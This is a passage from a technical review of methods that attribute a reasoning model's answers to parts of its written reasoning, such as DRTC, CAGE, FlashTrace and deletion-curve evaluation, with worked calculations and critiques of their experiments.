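In practice the weights are nearly equal. For R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model in the comparison, the largest of the eight weights had a median of 0.148, compared with 0.125 if all were equal. Replacing the learned weights with equal ones gave almost the same ranking in all four models Chang tested, with median correlations of 0.975 to 0.990.

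The intervention stops the pivot from attending to one earlier chunk, in every layer and every head, and leaves the rest of the computation alone, so it has reach (a). Let $s_{\tau_k}$ be the vector of log-probabilities that the model gives to every token in its vocabulary at the pivot, and let $s_{\tau_k}^{(-i)}$ be the same vector with chunk *i* blocked. DRTC then computes

$$e_{k,i} = s_{\tau_k} - s_{\tau_k}^{(-i)} \qquad\quad g = \frac{s_{\tau_8} - s_{\tau_1}}{\lVert s_{\tau_8} - s_{\tau_1} \rVert} \qquad\quad \delta_{k,i} = e_{k,i} \cdot g$$

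The vector *e* is the chunk's effect on the prediction. The vector *g* points from the prediction at the first pivot to the prediction at the last, and Chang treats it as the direction the trace took. Their product δ is the part of the effect along this direction. If *e* has length 4 and is at 60 degrees to *g*, then δ is 2. At 120 degrees, δ is −2, so the chunk pushed the prediction against the trace's direction.

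A further factor, the gate, depends on how much the chunk supported the likeliest token at the pivot. If blocking the chunk lowers that token's logit by $a_{k,i}$, the gate is

$$w_{k,i} = \sigma(\beta_k\, \hat a_{k,i})$$

where σ is the logistic function, $\hat a$ is a rescaled version of *a*, and $\beta_k$ is a constant for each pivot. Chang describes the gate as reducing the weight of chunks that don't reliably affect the pivot. But a chunk with $\hat a = 0$ still gets a weight of 0.5, and a chunk that strongly opposed the likeliest token gets a weight near 0. The gate therefore favours support over opposition more than it favours large effects over small ones.

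The final score adds up the contributions from all the pivots:

$$\text{DRTC}(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{8} u_k\, w_{k,i}\, \delta_{k,i}$$

In a simplified case with two pivots, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, a chunk has a gate of 0.88 and a δ of 1.5 at the first pivot, and a gate of 0.5 and a δ of −0.5 at the second. Its score is 0.6 × 0.88 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.69.

The formula favors early chunks regardless of what the model is doing. It sums a chunk's influence over the pivots that come after it, so a chunk at the start of the trace may have eight terms in its sum and a chunk near the end only one. Chunks after the last pivot get no score. This advantage may be why the opening chunk is among the highest-scoring in six of the paper's eight case studies, although it usually contains little more than a phrase like "Okay, let me try to tackle this problem". Averaging over the later pivots instead of summing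 would remove the advantage.

The direction *g* also weights every token in the vocabulary equally, however improbable. Suppose a plausible token doubles in probability between the first pivot and the last. Its log-probability rises by 0.69, which adds 0.48 to the squared length of the difference. If the log-probabilities of 100,000 tokens that the model would never write at either point each shift by 0.1, they add 1,000. The "direction of the trace" may then consist mostly of changes among these irrelevant tokens.

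The signs may also be misleading. Chang rescales the δ values within each pivot using their median and their typical distance from it. If the rescaling subtracts the median, a chunk with a small positive effect becomes negative whenever most other chunks have larger effects. A negative value would then mean that the chunk was less supportive than the median chunk, not that it was opposed.

### The comparison with four other methods

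The comparison used only R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Chang took 24 mathematics problems from a dataset by Bogdan and colleagues, had the model write one trace for each, and kept the text fixed for every method. The figures are medians over the 24 traces.

| Method | Rank correlation with DRTC | Top-5 overlap | Top-10 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
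| Smooth masking | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Occlusion | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Activation patching | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

A correlation of 0.53 means one ranking accounts for about 28 percent of the variation in the other. That is a moderate match, and 24 traces from one model are too few to conclude much from the difference between 0.53 and 0.45.

The overlaps look far better than the correlations. They appear to be Jaccard indices, which divide the number of chunks on both lists by the number on either. The top-ten medians of 0.67 and 0.82 can't be plain shares of ten, because the median of 24 such shares would be a multiple of 0.05. They do fit the Jaccard index. Two top-ten lists that share eight chunks contain twelve different chunks between them, which gives 8/12, or 0.67, and sharing nine gives 9/11, or 0.82. In the top five, 0.43 is 3/7, from three shared chunks, and 0.67 is 4/6, from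 four. So activation patching typically shared eight of its top ten chunks with DRTC, despite a correlation of almost zero.

Chance could produce such an overlap in a short trace. Two unrelated rankings of *N* chunks share on average

$$\frac{k^2}{N}$$

of their top *k*. For *k* = 10, the expected number is eight when *N* is 12.5 and nine when *N* is about 11. One of the case studies, from another model, lists scores for only six chunks. Any two top-five lists drawn from six chunks must share at least four. In one of the two case studies from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, all ten of the top chunks come from the first 14 chunks of the trace. If those 14 were the only ones with scores, chance alone would give seven shared chunks out of ten.

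Most of the traces were probably longer than that. Chang doesn't list the number of chunks per trace, but other figures for the same model allow a rough estimate. The top chunk typically accounted for 9.6 percent of the sum of absolute scores, the average absolute score was 0.494, and the top scores in the two case studies were 3.65 and 3.78. If the top score is 3.7, the sum is about 38.5, and dividing that by 0.494 gives about 78 chunks. With 78 chunks, two unrelated rankings would share one or two of their top ten by chance.

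If all those chunks took part in the comparison, the overlaps are well above chance, and activation patching's results need a different explanation. The tables in the case studies order chunks by absolute score. The overlaps may do the same while the correlations use signed scores. Suppose DRTC gives three chunks +3, +0.1 and −2, and another method gives them −3, +0.1 and +2. The two methods agree completely on which two chunks matter most, yet their rank correlation is −1. On this reading, patching found the influential chunks but not the direction of their influence. The comparison may also have ranked only part of each trace, in which case chance could still explain the overlaps. A correlation between absolute scores would help to distinguish these explanations.

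The comparison also depends on the target score. DRTC explains a shift along *g* at eight positions. Chang describes the other methods as explaining any chosen number at a target position, such as a logit, a probability or the directional score. A method that explained the directional score would have an advantage over one that explained a single token's logit, because DRTC also explains a directional shift. The order of the four methods is therefore evidence about the methods themselves only if they all had the same target.

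The rankings would not agree perfectly in any case, because occlusion and gradients cover reach (b) and DRTC covers only reach (a). If the model has since repeated a sentence's result, DRTC may give the original sentence little credit while a gradient gives it a lot.

A correlation of 0.04 isn't enough to judge activation patching, because Chang doesn't say which run supplied the replacement activations or at which layers they were inserted, and either choice can completely change a patching score. Patching also disagrees with a simpler score in *reward-lens* (2026), which compares two ways of scoring the parts of a reward model, a model that rates responses by how much people would like them. One is activation patching, and the other is attribution, which measures what each part adds directly to the final rating. Across the network's 64 parts, none of the six rank correlations was above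 0.3, and three were negative, including the only two that were statistically significant. Attribution gave higher scores to the last layers, which contribute directly to the rating, while patching gave higher scores to the first layers, because changing them affects everything computed afterwards. Attribution measures direct influence and patching measures total influence, so their disagreement doesn't show that either ranking is wrong.

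### How stable is DRTC's own ranking?

A method can't agree with an unstable ranking better than that ranking agrees with itself. Measurement theory expresses this as

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_X R_Y}$$

where $R_X$ and $R_Y$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning the correlation each would have with a repeat of itself. The formula strictly applies to ordinary correlations but is a fair guide for ranks.

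DRTC involves no sampling, so running it twice on one trace gives identical scores, but it is sensitive to its settings. With four pivots instead of eight, its ranking had a correlation of only 0.34 with the original, lower than the gradient-times-input ranking did. When Chang blocked attention in only some of the heads, the correlation with the full version ranged from 0.22 to 1.00.

If we treat 0.34 as DRTC's reliability and assume the other method is perfectly reliable, the highest observable correlation is √0.34, or 0.58. Gradient times input, at 0.53, would then be close to the limit, and occlusion's 0.30 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.51. This is too generous, because using other pivots doesn't repeat the same measurement. It measures which chunks influenced the model at other moments, so the rankings may differ even if both are correct.

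The size of the drop suggests that the choice of moments is not the only cause. The four highest-scoring pivots should all be among the original eight. Even if a chunk's effects at different pivots were completely unrelated, the average of eight equally weighted effects would correlate at 4/√(4 × 8), or 0.71, with the average of four of them. The observed correlation of 0.34 is less than half of that. A likely reason is *g*, which depends only on the first and last pivots. If the four strongest pivots are scattered at random among the eight, they include both end points in only 15 of 70 cases. In the other cases the direction changes, and the sign of every score may change too. Chunks near the end also lose their scores if the last pivot moves earlier. Defining *g* from more than two predictions might make the ranking more stable.

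Chang also reports a correlation of exactly 1.000 between two configurations of DRTC. The configurations differ only in whether the software records an additional diagnostic, which does not affect the scores. The correlation therefore shows that the code behaves as intended, but it is not evidence of stability.

We can use the same formula to check whether sampling noise explains the correlation of 0.20 that Bogdan and colleagues found between attention masking and resampling. Masking is deterministic, so if noise were the only source of disagreement, resampling's reliability would have to be 0.04. Generating all the continuations again would then produce an almost unrelated ranking. That much noise seems unlikely with 100 continuations for each sentence, so most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the two methods measure.

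### Stronger effects than random text

Chang tested whether DRTC's interventions are stronger than arbitrary ones. For each pivot, DRTC selects an associated span of earlier text and blocks attention to it. The control instead blocks attention to a random span of the same length. Blocking the associated spans had a larger effect in all four models, but the differences were small. The median effect for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was 1.29 with associated spans and 1.21 with random ones. For Ministral-3B-Reasoning, it was 1.07 and 1.03. The confidence intervals overlapped in both models.

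The control matches the length of the spans but not their distance from the pivot. Chunks next to a pivot had average scores two to three times as high as chunks at least five positions away, so if the associated spans tend to be closer to the pivot than the random ones, distance alone could account for a 7 percent difference. Chang argues that proximity can't explain the result because distance-matched random spans would then do as well, but the random spans were drawn uniformly from the whole trace. As described, the sampling rule even allows spans after the pivot, where blocking does nothing because a position can't attend to later text.

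The control also keeps the same pivots and changes only the method for choosing what to block, so it can't show that uncertain positions are better places to test than ordinary ones. Moving the pivots to random positions would test that.

A larger run repeated the control on 500 problems from the MATH dataset, again with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The associated spans had the stronger effect in 355 traces, or 71 percent, and the median difference was 0.409. With that many traces, chance is no longer a plausible explanation, but distance still is because the design was the same. The run didn't extend the comparison with gradients, smooth masking, occlusion and patching, which still rests on 24 traces.

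Chang presents DRTC as producing a short list of influential chunks, and the scores are somewhat concentrated. The top 5 percent of chunks held 23 to 28 percent of the total absolute score, depending on the model. In a trace of 78 chunks, the top 4 would therefore leave more than 70 percent of the total to the other 74. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all chunks score the same and close to 1 when a single chunk holds the whole total, was between 0.50 and 0.58. Random scores from a normal distribution centred on zero would also be somewhat concentrated, with about 15 percent of the total in the top 5 percent of chunks and a Gini coefficient of 0.41.

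The case studies give mixed evidence about what the top chunks contain. In R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's trace for the base-16 problem, one of the two highest-scoring chunks includes "Wait, that can't" and the other includes "Wait, hold on, maybe I misread the problem". Resampling also gives weight to backtracking, though that result comes from another model's trace. In a problem about the roots of two cubic polynomials, Chang interprets the top chunk as the step where the model turns the equation into a constraint on the roots, but the chunk only finishes copying the equation and begins "We need to find the number".

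### Do the top chunks matter for the answer?

DRTC measures influence on the model's predictions at pivots, and Chang stresses that a chunk can redirect the model there without changing the answer. To check the effect on the answer separately, Chang blended the embeddings of DRTC's top-ranked chunks partly towards a replacement, kept the rest of the text fixed, and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct answer. Chang compared this with the result for random chunks at matching positions, a stricter control than the one for spans, which did not account for distance.

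In 19 cases that passed a stability filter, the top chunks lowered the log-probability by a median of 0.34 nats more than the random ones did, which is equivalent to reducing a probability by about 29 percent. The top chunks had the larger effect in 14 of the 19 cases. If they were no more important than random chunks, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 6 percent of the time.

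Even that figure overstates the evidence, since it comes from the most favourable of the settings that Chang scanned. Even if the top chunks didn't matter at all, someone who tried five unrelated settings would have about a 15 percent chance of seeing 14 or more cases in the expected direction at least once. Settings tried on the same traces are related, so the true correction is smaller, but it still moves the result further from significance. The check is weak evidence that DRTC finds text that matters for the answer.

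The check is harder to interpret because its target is the correct answer. DRTC gives a positive score to text that pushed the model in the direction its trace took. If the trace was leading to a wrong answer, removing that text could make the correct answer more likely. Scoring the answer the model gave would avoid this problem.

More importantly, the control chunks were random, not the top chunks of gradient times input or occlusion. The study can therefore show that the methods disagree, but not which is right. Gradient times input and smooth masking might have done better than DRTC at this check, because both concern changes to the embeddings and DRTC never changes them. Running the check on every method's top chunks, in the same traces and with one setting fixed beforehand, would have taken little extra computation.

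### Gradients against resampling

DRTC is only one kind of intervention, and its reach is too narrow to substitute well for resampling. Chang leaves a direct comparison with resampling to future work, and no published study appears to report a rank correlation between gradient scores and resampling scores on the same traces.

The nearest experiment is by Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*. They measure the influence of step $s_i$ on a later step $s_j$ as

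$$I(s_i, s_j) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \sum_{t \in s_j} P_t}{\partial E_{s_i}} \right\rVert_F$$

where $P_t$ is the probability of token *t* in the later step, $E_{s_i}$ contains the embeddings of the earlier one, and the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared slopes. This is a gradient norm, so it has no sign. A step's rank depends on its average influence on the steps after it.

They then try to remove steps one at a time, starting with the lowest-ranked. After each removal, the model must answer immediately, five times. The removal stands only if at least four answers are correct and the shortened text is still reasonably probable for the model. A good ranking should leave few steps. They run this test with five models on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and HARP, using only problems that the models could not solve without reasoning. They also cut each trace off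 where it first contains enough to give the answer.

Removing steps by gradient ranking left 18 to 31 percent of them, while removing them in random order left 22 to 33 percent. The gradient ranking left fewer steps in nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset, by 1.7 to 4.0 percentage points. The exception was OLMo-3 on HARP, where the gradient ranking left 26.3 percent and random order left 24.1 percent. Gemini-2.5-Pro read the traces and judged which steps mattered, and its rankings left 31 to 43 percent, which was worse than random order every time.

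Nikankin and colleagues take this as evidence that a model's internals contain more information about importance than its words do. The small advantage over random order is better evidence of how good gradient rankings are. Much of the shortening comes from the procedure itself, which tests each removal and reverses the harmful ones, so even a random order ends with a short list. The gradient version also discarded steps with little influence before the removals began, which the random version did not. The advantage may therefore come from discarding those steps in bulk rather than from the order of the rest.

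This experiment isn't resampling either, because the model produces new answers but no new reasoning. It therefore misses the same effects as other tests that force an answer. It also tests sets of steps rather than each step's score, so if a result appears twice, the order of removal determines which copy counts as important.

A rank correlation with resampling would be undefined on problems where every step gets the same resampling score. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes one such case, a logical expression that a strong model evaluates correctly from any point in its reasoning. A gradient method would still produce a full ranking, because the derivatives differ from token to token. Bogdan and colleagues avoid part of this problem by leaving out the sentences after the point where more than 98 percent of continuations give the same answer, so their comparison covers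 only the earlier part of each trace.

Chang used problems from the dataset that Bogdan and colleagues built for resampling, but had smaller models write new traces for them. The resampling scores are for sentences in the original traces, so they can't be compared with the DRTC or gradient scores for the new traces.

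## Why does credit stop at the steps just before the answer?

Once the pens trace contains "36 − 5 = 31", the model can complete "Answer:" by copying 31 from the previous sentence. A method that scores text by its contribution to the answer will give most of the credit to that sentence and may give almost none to the prompt, even though the prompt supplied every figure. Someone who wants to know which clause of a contract led to a model's legal conclusion may learn only that the model copied the conclusion from its own last step.

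### How much credit the reasoning takes

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this absorption in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, which introduced FlashTrace. They gave Qwen-3 8B a variable-tracking task, in which the model has to follow a chain of assignments, such as X1 = 7 and X2 = X1, scattered through unrelated text. The model answered correctly with and without written reasoning. They used AttnLRP, the relevance propagation method, to score how much each earlier token contributed to the answer. Reasoning tokens received about 80 percent of the total score, and over 90 percent when the reasoning was longer.

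They also ranked the prompt tokens alone and measured what share of the tokens in the relevant assignments were in the top 10 percent. This recovery rate was 26 percent when the model answered directly and under 10 percent when it reasoned first. A random ranking would recover 10 percent on average, so the ranking was no better than chance when the model reasoned first.

Absorption alone can't explain the drop in recovery, because the order of the prompt tokens must have changed as well. If the reasoning had only reduced each prompt token's score to a tenth of its former value, the order would have stayed the same.

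These percentages come from a single example. The paper's main text attributes the recovery rates to AttnLRP, but an appendix attributes them to a perturbation-based method. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that credit stays close to the answer, from models that reason about images. When scoring counted only what each token receives directly through attention, 58 percent of a generated token's credit fell on the 20 tokens just before it. The image received 0.7 percent of the answer's credit.

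### An error or a narrower question?

Whether absorption is an error depends on which reach of influence is being measured. Under reaches (a) and (b), the reasoning text stays fixed, so it still contains "31" even if the prompt changes. A low score for the prompt is then correct, because the model would probably still answer 31 without the prompt. Under reach (c), where the model may write different reasoning, the same low score is wrong, because the model would never have written 31 without the prompt's figures.

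The change in how the prompt tokens rank may also be correct. When the reasoning already states all the figures, the answer may still depend on the prompt for other things, such as an instruction to give a whole number, which should then outrank the figures in the prompt. One can check this by masking those figures, keeping the reasoning in place, and measuring the answer's probability. If the appendix is right that the scores came from perturbation, Pan and colleagues did roughly this, and the low recovery rate describes the model's behaviour. If the scores came from AttnLRP, errors in the method could also be responsible for the low rate.

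A simple remedy is to explain the reasoning and the answer together, as DeltaTrace can, which credits the prompt for the words of the reasoning. But this also means explaining every choice of phrasing in the reasoning, whether or not it affected the answer. CAGE and FlashTrace instead start from the answer and pass the credit for each reasoning step back to whatever that step depended on.

### CAGE: adding up the paths

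*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduces CAGE, a method that builds a graph with one node for each sentence of the prompt and the response. CAGE can use any attribution method, such as occlusion or integrated gradients, to score how much each generated sentence depended on every earlier sentence. For each generated sentence, it sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their total, so the earlier sentences' shares of the credit add up to 1. To score a prompt sentence, it multiplies the shares along each path from that sentence to the answer and adds up the products.

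Suppose a prompt sentence X leads to a step M, which leads to the answer A. Occlusion gives these results:

| Sentence removed | Sentence scored | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| X | M | 2.0 nats |
| M | A | 3.0 nats |
| X, with M's words kept | A | 0.2 nats |

Scoring the answer directly gives X a share of 0.2/3.2, or about 6 percent, and M the other 94 percent. CAGE then passes M's credit back. Since M has no source except X, X's share of M is 1, and its total becomes

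$$0.0625 + 0.9375 \times 1 = 1$$

For a whole trace, let *A* be the matrix of shares, with one row for each sentence that receives influence. The entry of *A*² for a pair of sentences adds up all the two-step paths between them, *A*³ the three-step paths, and so on:

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

The series ends because a sentence can depend only on earlier ones.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models, three datasets and five base methods. They removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. In all 120 comparisons, the probability fell faster with CAGE's ranking than with the usual approach, which keeps only the direct scores for the prompt. The average improvement was 11 to 16 percent, depending on the set of tests.

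Their other test is less convincing. They inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic problems and counted a real sentence as covered if its share of the credit was between half and one and a half times an equal split among the real sentences. CAGE raised average coverage across the four models from 0.23 to 0.43 with occlusion and from 0.42 to 0.45 with integrated gradients. But this measure favors even scores. In a problem with three real sentences and three irrelevant ones, giving every sentence one sixth of the credit would produce perfect coverage, because one sixth is half of one third. CAGE tends to spread credit across the prompt, so some of its gain may come from evenness alone.

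The paper reports no runtimes, but the amount of computation depends heavily on the base method. Occlusion needs only one run per sentence, because removing a sentence shows its effect on all later ones. The integrated-gradients version scores each generated token separately at 20 points, which takes about 84,000 passes for a trace of 4,208 tokens.

### FlashTrace: scoring a whole span at once

FlashTrace reduces this cost by scoring all the tokens of a target span together. In each attention head, position *i* takes in the vector $v_j$ from an earlier position *j*, multiplied by the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$. Since $v_j$ doesn't depend on *i*, the contribution of *j* to a span *S* is

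$$Z_{j \to S} = \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij} v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

If three answer tokens give position *j* attention weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, FlashTrace adds these to get 0.6 and multiplies $v_j$ once. It then compares the contribution with *Y*, the sum of the span's own hidden states:

$$\text{score} = \max\big(0,\; \lVert Y \rVert_1 - \lVert Y - Z \rVert_1\big)$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. If *Y* is (3, 1), a contribution of (2, 0) scores 4 − 2 = 2. A contribution of (−1, 0) points the other way and scores 0. FlashTrace rescales the scores within each layer and adds them up over heads and layers.

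These scores describe where the content of the hidden states came from. They don't involve the probability of "31" or of any alternative, and Pan and colleagues say the scores measure a contribution of information rather than a direct causal effect. Because vectors are added before scoring, opposite contributions to two answer tokens can cancel, although Pan and colleagues didn't see this harm their results.

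To get past the reasoning, FlashTrace repeats the calculation with the reasoning tokens as the target, each weighted by its score from the previous round. Suppose the first round gives 0.1 of the credit to the prompt and 0.9 to the reasoning, and the next round gives 0.4 to the prompt and 0.6 to the reasoning. The prompt's total is then

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.46$$

The remaining 0.54 of the credit is still on the reasoning. Another round with the same split would raise the prompt's total to about 0.68. Pan and colleagues use one extra round in their experiments and leave out whatever credit remains.

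The FlashTrace experiments mainly used Qwen-3 8B, with 100 correctly answered examples for most tasks. On variable tracking, FlashTrace recovered 51 to 76 percent of the relevant prompt tokens. AttnLRP recovered 17 to 23 percent, and Information Flow Routes (IFR), the method FlashTrace builds on, recovered 14 to 25 percent. On tasks that only required finding facts in a long text, FlashTrace's lead over IFR was smaller, and in one setting IFR did slightly better.

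It isn't clear that the extra round is responsible for these gains. Pan and colleagues varied the number of rounds only on MorehopQA, a dataset of multi-step questions. They removed prompt tokens in order of their scores and measured the average probability of the response, where lower is better. FlashTrace scored 0.127 with no extra rounds, 0.128 with one and 0.133 with three, yet Pan and colleagues write that one round significantly improves the result. IFR scored 0.146, so most of FlashTrace's advantage on this dataset came from scoring the answer as one span instead of averaging over its tokens. Moving credit from the reasoning to the prompt affects this test only if it changes how the prompt tokens rank.

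FlashTrace's speed advantage is clearer, but it depends on the target's length. For a 5,000-token target, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds and IFR took over 38 minutes. When the other methods had to explain only a short answer to a question with 4,096 tokens of context, FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds, IFR 12.7 and AttnLRP 2.6. Pan and colleagues also compared FlashTrace with a version that traces every reasoning token separately. That version took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.72, but its deletion score was somewhat better, at 0.116.

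FlashTrace works best when a few specific words in the prompt support the answer. Pan and colleagues report that it can miss evidence spread thinly over many tokens and that it sometimes gives too much credit to punctuation and connecting words.

### The vision-language tests

In September 2026, Yuan and colleagues compared FlashTrace with seven other methods, including VTRACE, their own, on six benchmarks of questions about images. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote one response to each question, and all the methods explained that response. The researchers then removed the highest-ranked image patches and words first, or restored them first after removing everything. A good ranking makes the probability of the response fall quickly in the removal test and recover quickly in the restoration test. Here are averages over the six benchmarks for four of the methods, calculated from the published scores:

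| Method | Image and text: restoring (higher is better) | Image and text: removing (lower is better) | Image only: restoring | Image only: removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTRACE | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| FlashTrace | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| AttnLRP | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| IFR | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.39 |

FlashTrace came second when the ranking covered both image and text, but had no clear lead over AttnLRP when the ranking covered only the image. The results also vary between models. On InternVL3.5-8B, FlashTrace narrowly beat VTRACE in one of the removal tests. These tests are weak evidence of how FlashTrace would rank the steps of a written trace, because it was designed for text and the tests come from the developers of a competing method.

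VTRACE also adds up all the paths through the reasoning. Without this step, the score for restoring image and text fell from 0.61 to 0.47. In one example, a police officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct credit and 2nd once VTRACE counted every path. By contrast, extra rounds hardly mattered for FlashTrace on MorehopQA. The two experiments used different models, data and scoring rules, so they don't show how much path tracing helps in general.

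### Can one multiply scores along a path?

Multiplying along paths is exact in a linear system when each number is a direct effect, as in the linear example from physics education research. CAGE's numbers differ from direct effects in several ways. Walker and Ewetz partly acknowledge this when they describe the graph as an abstraction rather than a picture of the model's internal computation.

The most serious difficulty is that X may affect one aspect of M while the answer depends on another. Suppose the prompt asks for full sentences and states that Ana gives away 5 pens. Removing the style instruction lowers M's log-probability by 6 nats, because the model would have phrased M differently. Removing the fact about the pens lowers it by 4 nats. CAGE then passes 60 percent of M's credit to the style instruction, although the answer depends only on the number in M. Scoring tokens instead of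 sentences reduces the problem, because the number gets its own score.

Dividing by the total also discards the size of an effect. If removing X had lowered the log-probability of M by only 0.02 nats instead of 2, X would still have received all of M's credit. CAGE always gives the whole prompt a total credit of 1 for each generated sentence it explains, so it can rank the prompt's sentences but can't show that an answer came mostly from the model's memory rather than the prompt.

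Setting negative scores to zero removes some genuine support. For example, a note in the prompt that leading zeros don't count might prevent a wrong step that would have led the model away from the right answer. The two negative effects combine into a positive one, but CAGE drops both. FlashTrace's scores can't be negative either. Walker and Ewetz justify the restriction by showing that raw scores can grow out of control or keep changing sign when multiplied over many steps.

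The experiments only partly support the normalisation. With occlusion on Qwen 3 8B, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.241 for direct scores, 0.214 for paths with the raw scores, and 0.186 for CAGE. But with a combination of attention and integrated gradients, removing the normalisation while still excluding negative scores did slightly better than CAGE, scoring 0.346 against CAGE's 0.351. Better deletion scores also show only that a ranking is more useful, not that its path products equal real effects.

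Another problem is that, with occlusion, adding the path through M counts some influence twice. Occlusion scores have reach (b), so the measured effect of X on A already includes the influence that passes through M's hidden states. Avoiding this would require scores for direct reading alone, such as those from blocking attention at a single position.

VTRACE avoids dividing each token's scores by their total, but this gives early tokens an advantage. It divides all the direct scores by the largest one and then adds up the paths. If every earlier token had a direct score *w* on every later one, the total for two tokens *d* positions apart would be

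$$R = w(1 + w)^{d-1}$$

With *w* = 0.1, a token 50 positions back would get about 107 times the credit of the token directly before the target, only because more paths lead from it. Real scores are uneven and mostly much smaller, so the effect may be weak in practice. Even so, a shift of credit towards the beginning isn't by itself evidence that the beginning mattered. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the share of credit from more than 20 positions back rose to 75 percent once they added all the paths.

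One could test path products directly by removing X, having the model regenerate M and A many times, and comparing the change in the answer with the predicted effect. None of these three papers does this. Their deletion tests keep the response fixed, so they can't measure reach (c), the influence path tracing is meant to recover.

### Effects on which words the model writes

A path through a stored trace can show that a prompt sentence made the words of M more likely, but not what the model would have written instead or which answer would have followed. An ordinary gradient has the same limitation because it treats the sampled words as constants.

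Reinforcement learning has a standard way around this, called a policy gradient. The research post *Circuit discovery through chain of thought using policy gradients* proposes using it for attribution. The post concerns internal components such as attention heads, but the same mathematics applies to a chunk of text. Let *z* be the strength of the chunk, from 0 for fully replaced to 1 for intact, and let *R*(*y*) be 1 if a trace *y* ends in the answer "31" and 0 if it doesn't. The average of *R* is the share of traces that end in "31", and its derivative is

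$$\frac{d}{dz}\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_y R(y)\, \frac{d\,p_z(y)}{dz} = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(y) \sum_t \frac{d}{dz} \log p_z(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

The second step uses the fact that the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. This turns the sum over all possible traces into an average that the experimenter can estimate from a sample. For each sampled trace, the experimenter adds up how much each word's log-probability would rise if the chunk were strengthened, and counts the total only if the trace ends in "31".

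Suppose the model writes a correct M in 90 percent of traces and answers 31 exactly when M is correct. A slight strengthening of C raises the chance of a correct M at a rate of 0.3. On a stored trace with a correct M, the answer is certain whatever *z* is, so the ordinary gradient of the answer is 0. The derivative of the log-probability of a correct M is 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33. Averaging over traces gives 0.9 × 0.33 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.3, the effect the ordinary gradient missed.

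The rate of 0.3 applies only near *z* = 1. The post therefore combines the policy gradient with integrated gradients, sampling new traces at several values of *z* and averaging the slopes. In the pens example, where the share of "31" falls from 90 to 37 percent without C, the averaged slope would be 0.53.

Noise is the main practical difficulty. Every word in the trace adds a term to the sum, including words unrelated to the answer. These terms average out to zero over many traces, but not within a single one. If each of 4,000 words adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, their sum has a standard deviation of about 3.2, ten times the effect of 0.3. Estimating that effect to within a standard error of 0.03 would take about 10,000 traces. Subtracting the average of *R* from each trace's result, a common noise-reduction method in reinforcement learning, would lower this to about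 1,700 traces, which is still nearly 7 million generated tokens. Each trace also needs a backward pass.

One sample of traces can be used to score every chunk they all share, such as the sentences of the prompt, whereas resampling needs a new set of continuations for each chunk. But a sentence from the middle of a trace appears in other traces only if the experimenter fixes the text up to that point, so scoring every step of a long trace would require many separate samples.

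The author hadn't implemented the method when the post appeared, partly because common software for fast text generation can't blend inputs as the method requires. One commenter doubted that it would work on long reasoning, where a small early change can lead to a completely different trace. The author conceded that generating many traces with and without a component might give a less noisy estimate.

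## How can one tell which ranking is right?

Nobody knows which chunks of text a model really used, so researchers test rankings indirectly. Most often, they remove the highest-ranked text first and record how quickly the output becomes less probable. They also put a fact the model needs for its answer into the prompt, then check whether that fact ranks near the top.

### Deletion curves

Suppose a stored answer has a log-probability of −0.1 when all four chunks of a text are present and −4.1 when all four are gone. Two methods rank the chunks in opposite orders, and the experimenter removes them one at a time. To make different texts comparable, the experimenter rescales each log-probability *F* so that the full text counts as 1 and the empty text as 0:

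$$r = \frac{F - F_{\text{empty}}}{F_{\text{full}} - F_{\text{empty}}}$$

| Chunks removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order A, B, C, D: log-probability | −0.1 | −2.1 | −3.3 | −3.7 | −4.1 |
| Order A, B, C, D: rescaled | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Order D, C, B, A: log-probability | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.9 | −2.5 | −4.1 |
| Order D, C, B, A: rescaled | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

Plotting the rescaled values gives the deletion curve. The area under it is 0.325 for the order that starts with A and 0.65 for the other, so the order that starts with A is better. Researchers often call this area RISE, though in the paper it comes from, RISE is the name of an attribution method. *RISE* (2018) used deletion and insertion scores to compare explanations of image classifiers.

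The area depends only on the order of the chunks. Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) also tests the sizes of the scores. At each step it adds the gap between the rescaled log-probability and the share of the total attribution score that belongs to chunks still in the text. If a method gives A, B, C and D scores of 5, 3, 1 and 1, the remaining shares are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. These match the curve exactly, so MAS equals the area, 0.325. Scores of 7, 2, 0.5 and 0.5 produce the same order but exaggerate the importance of A, so MAS rises to 0.41.

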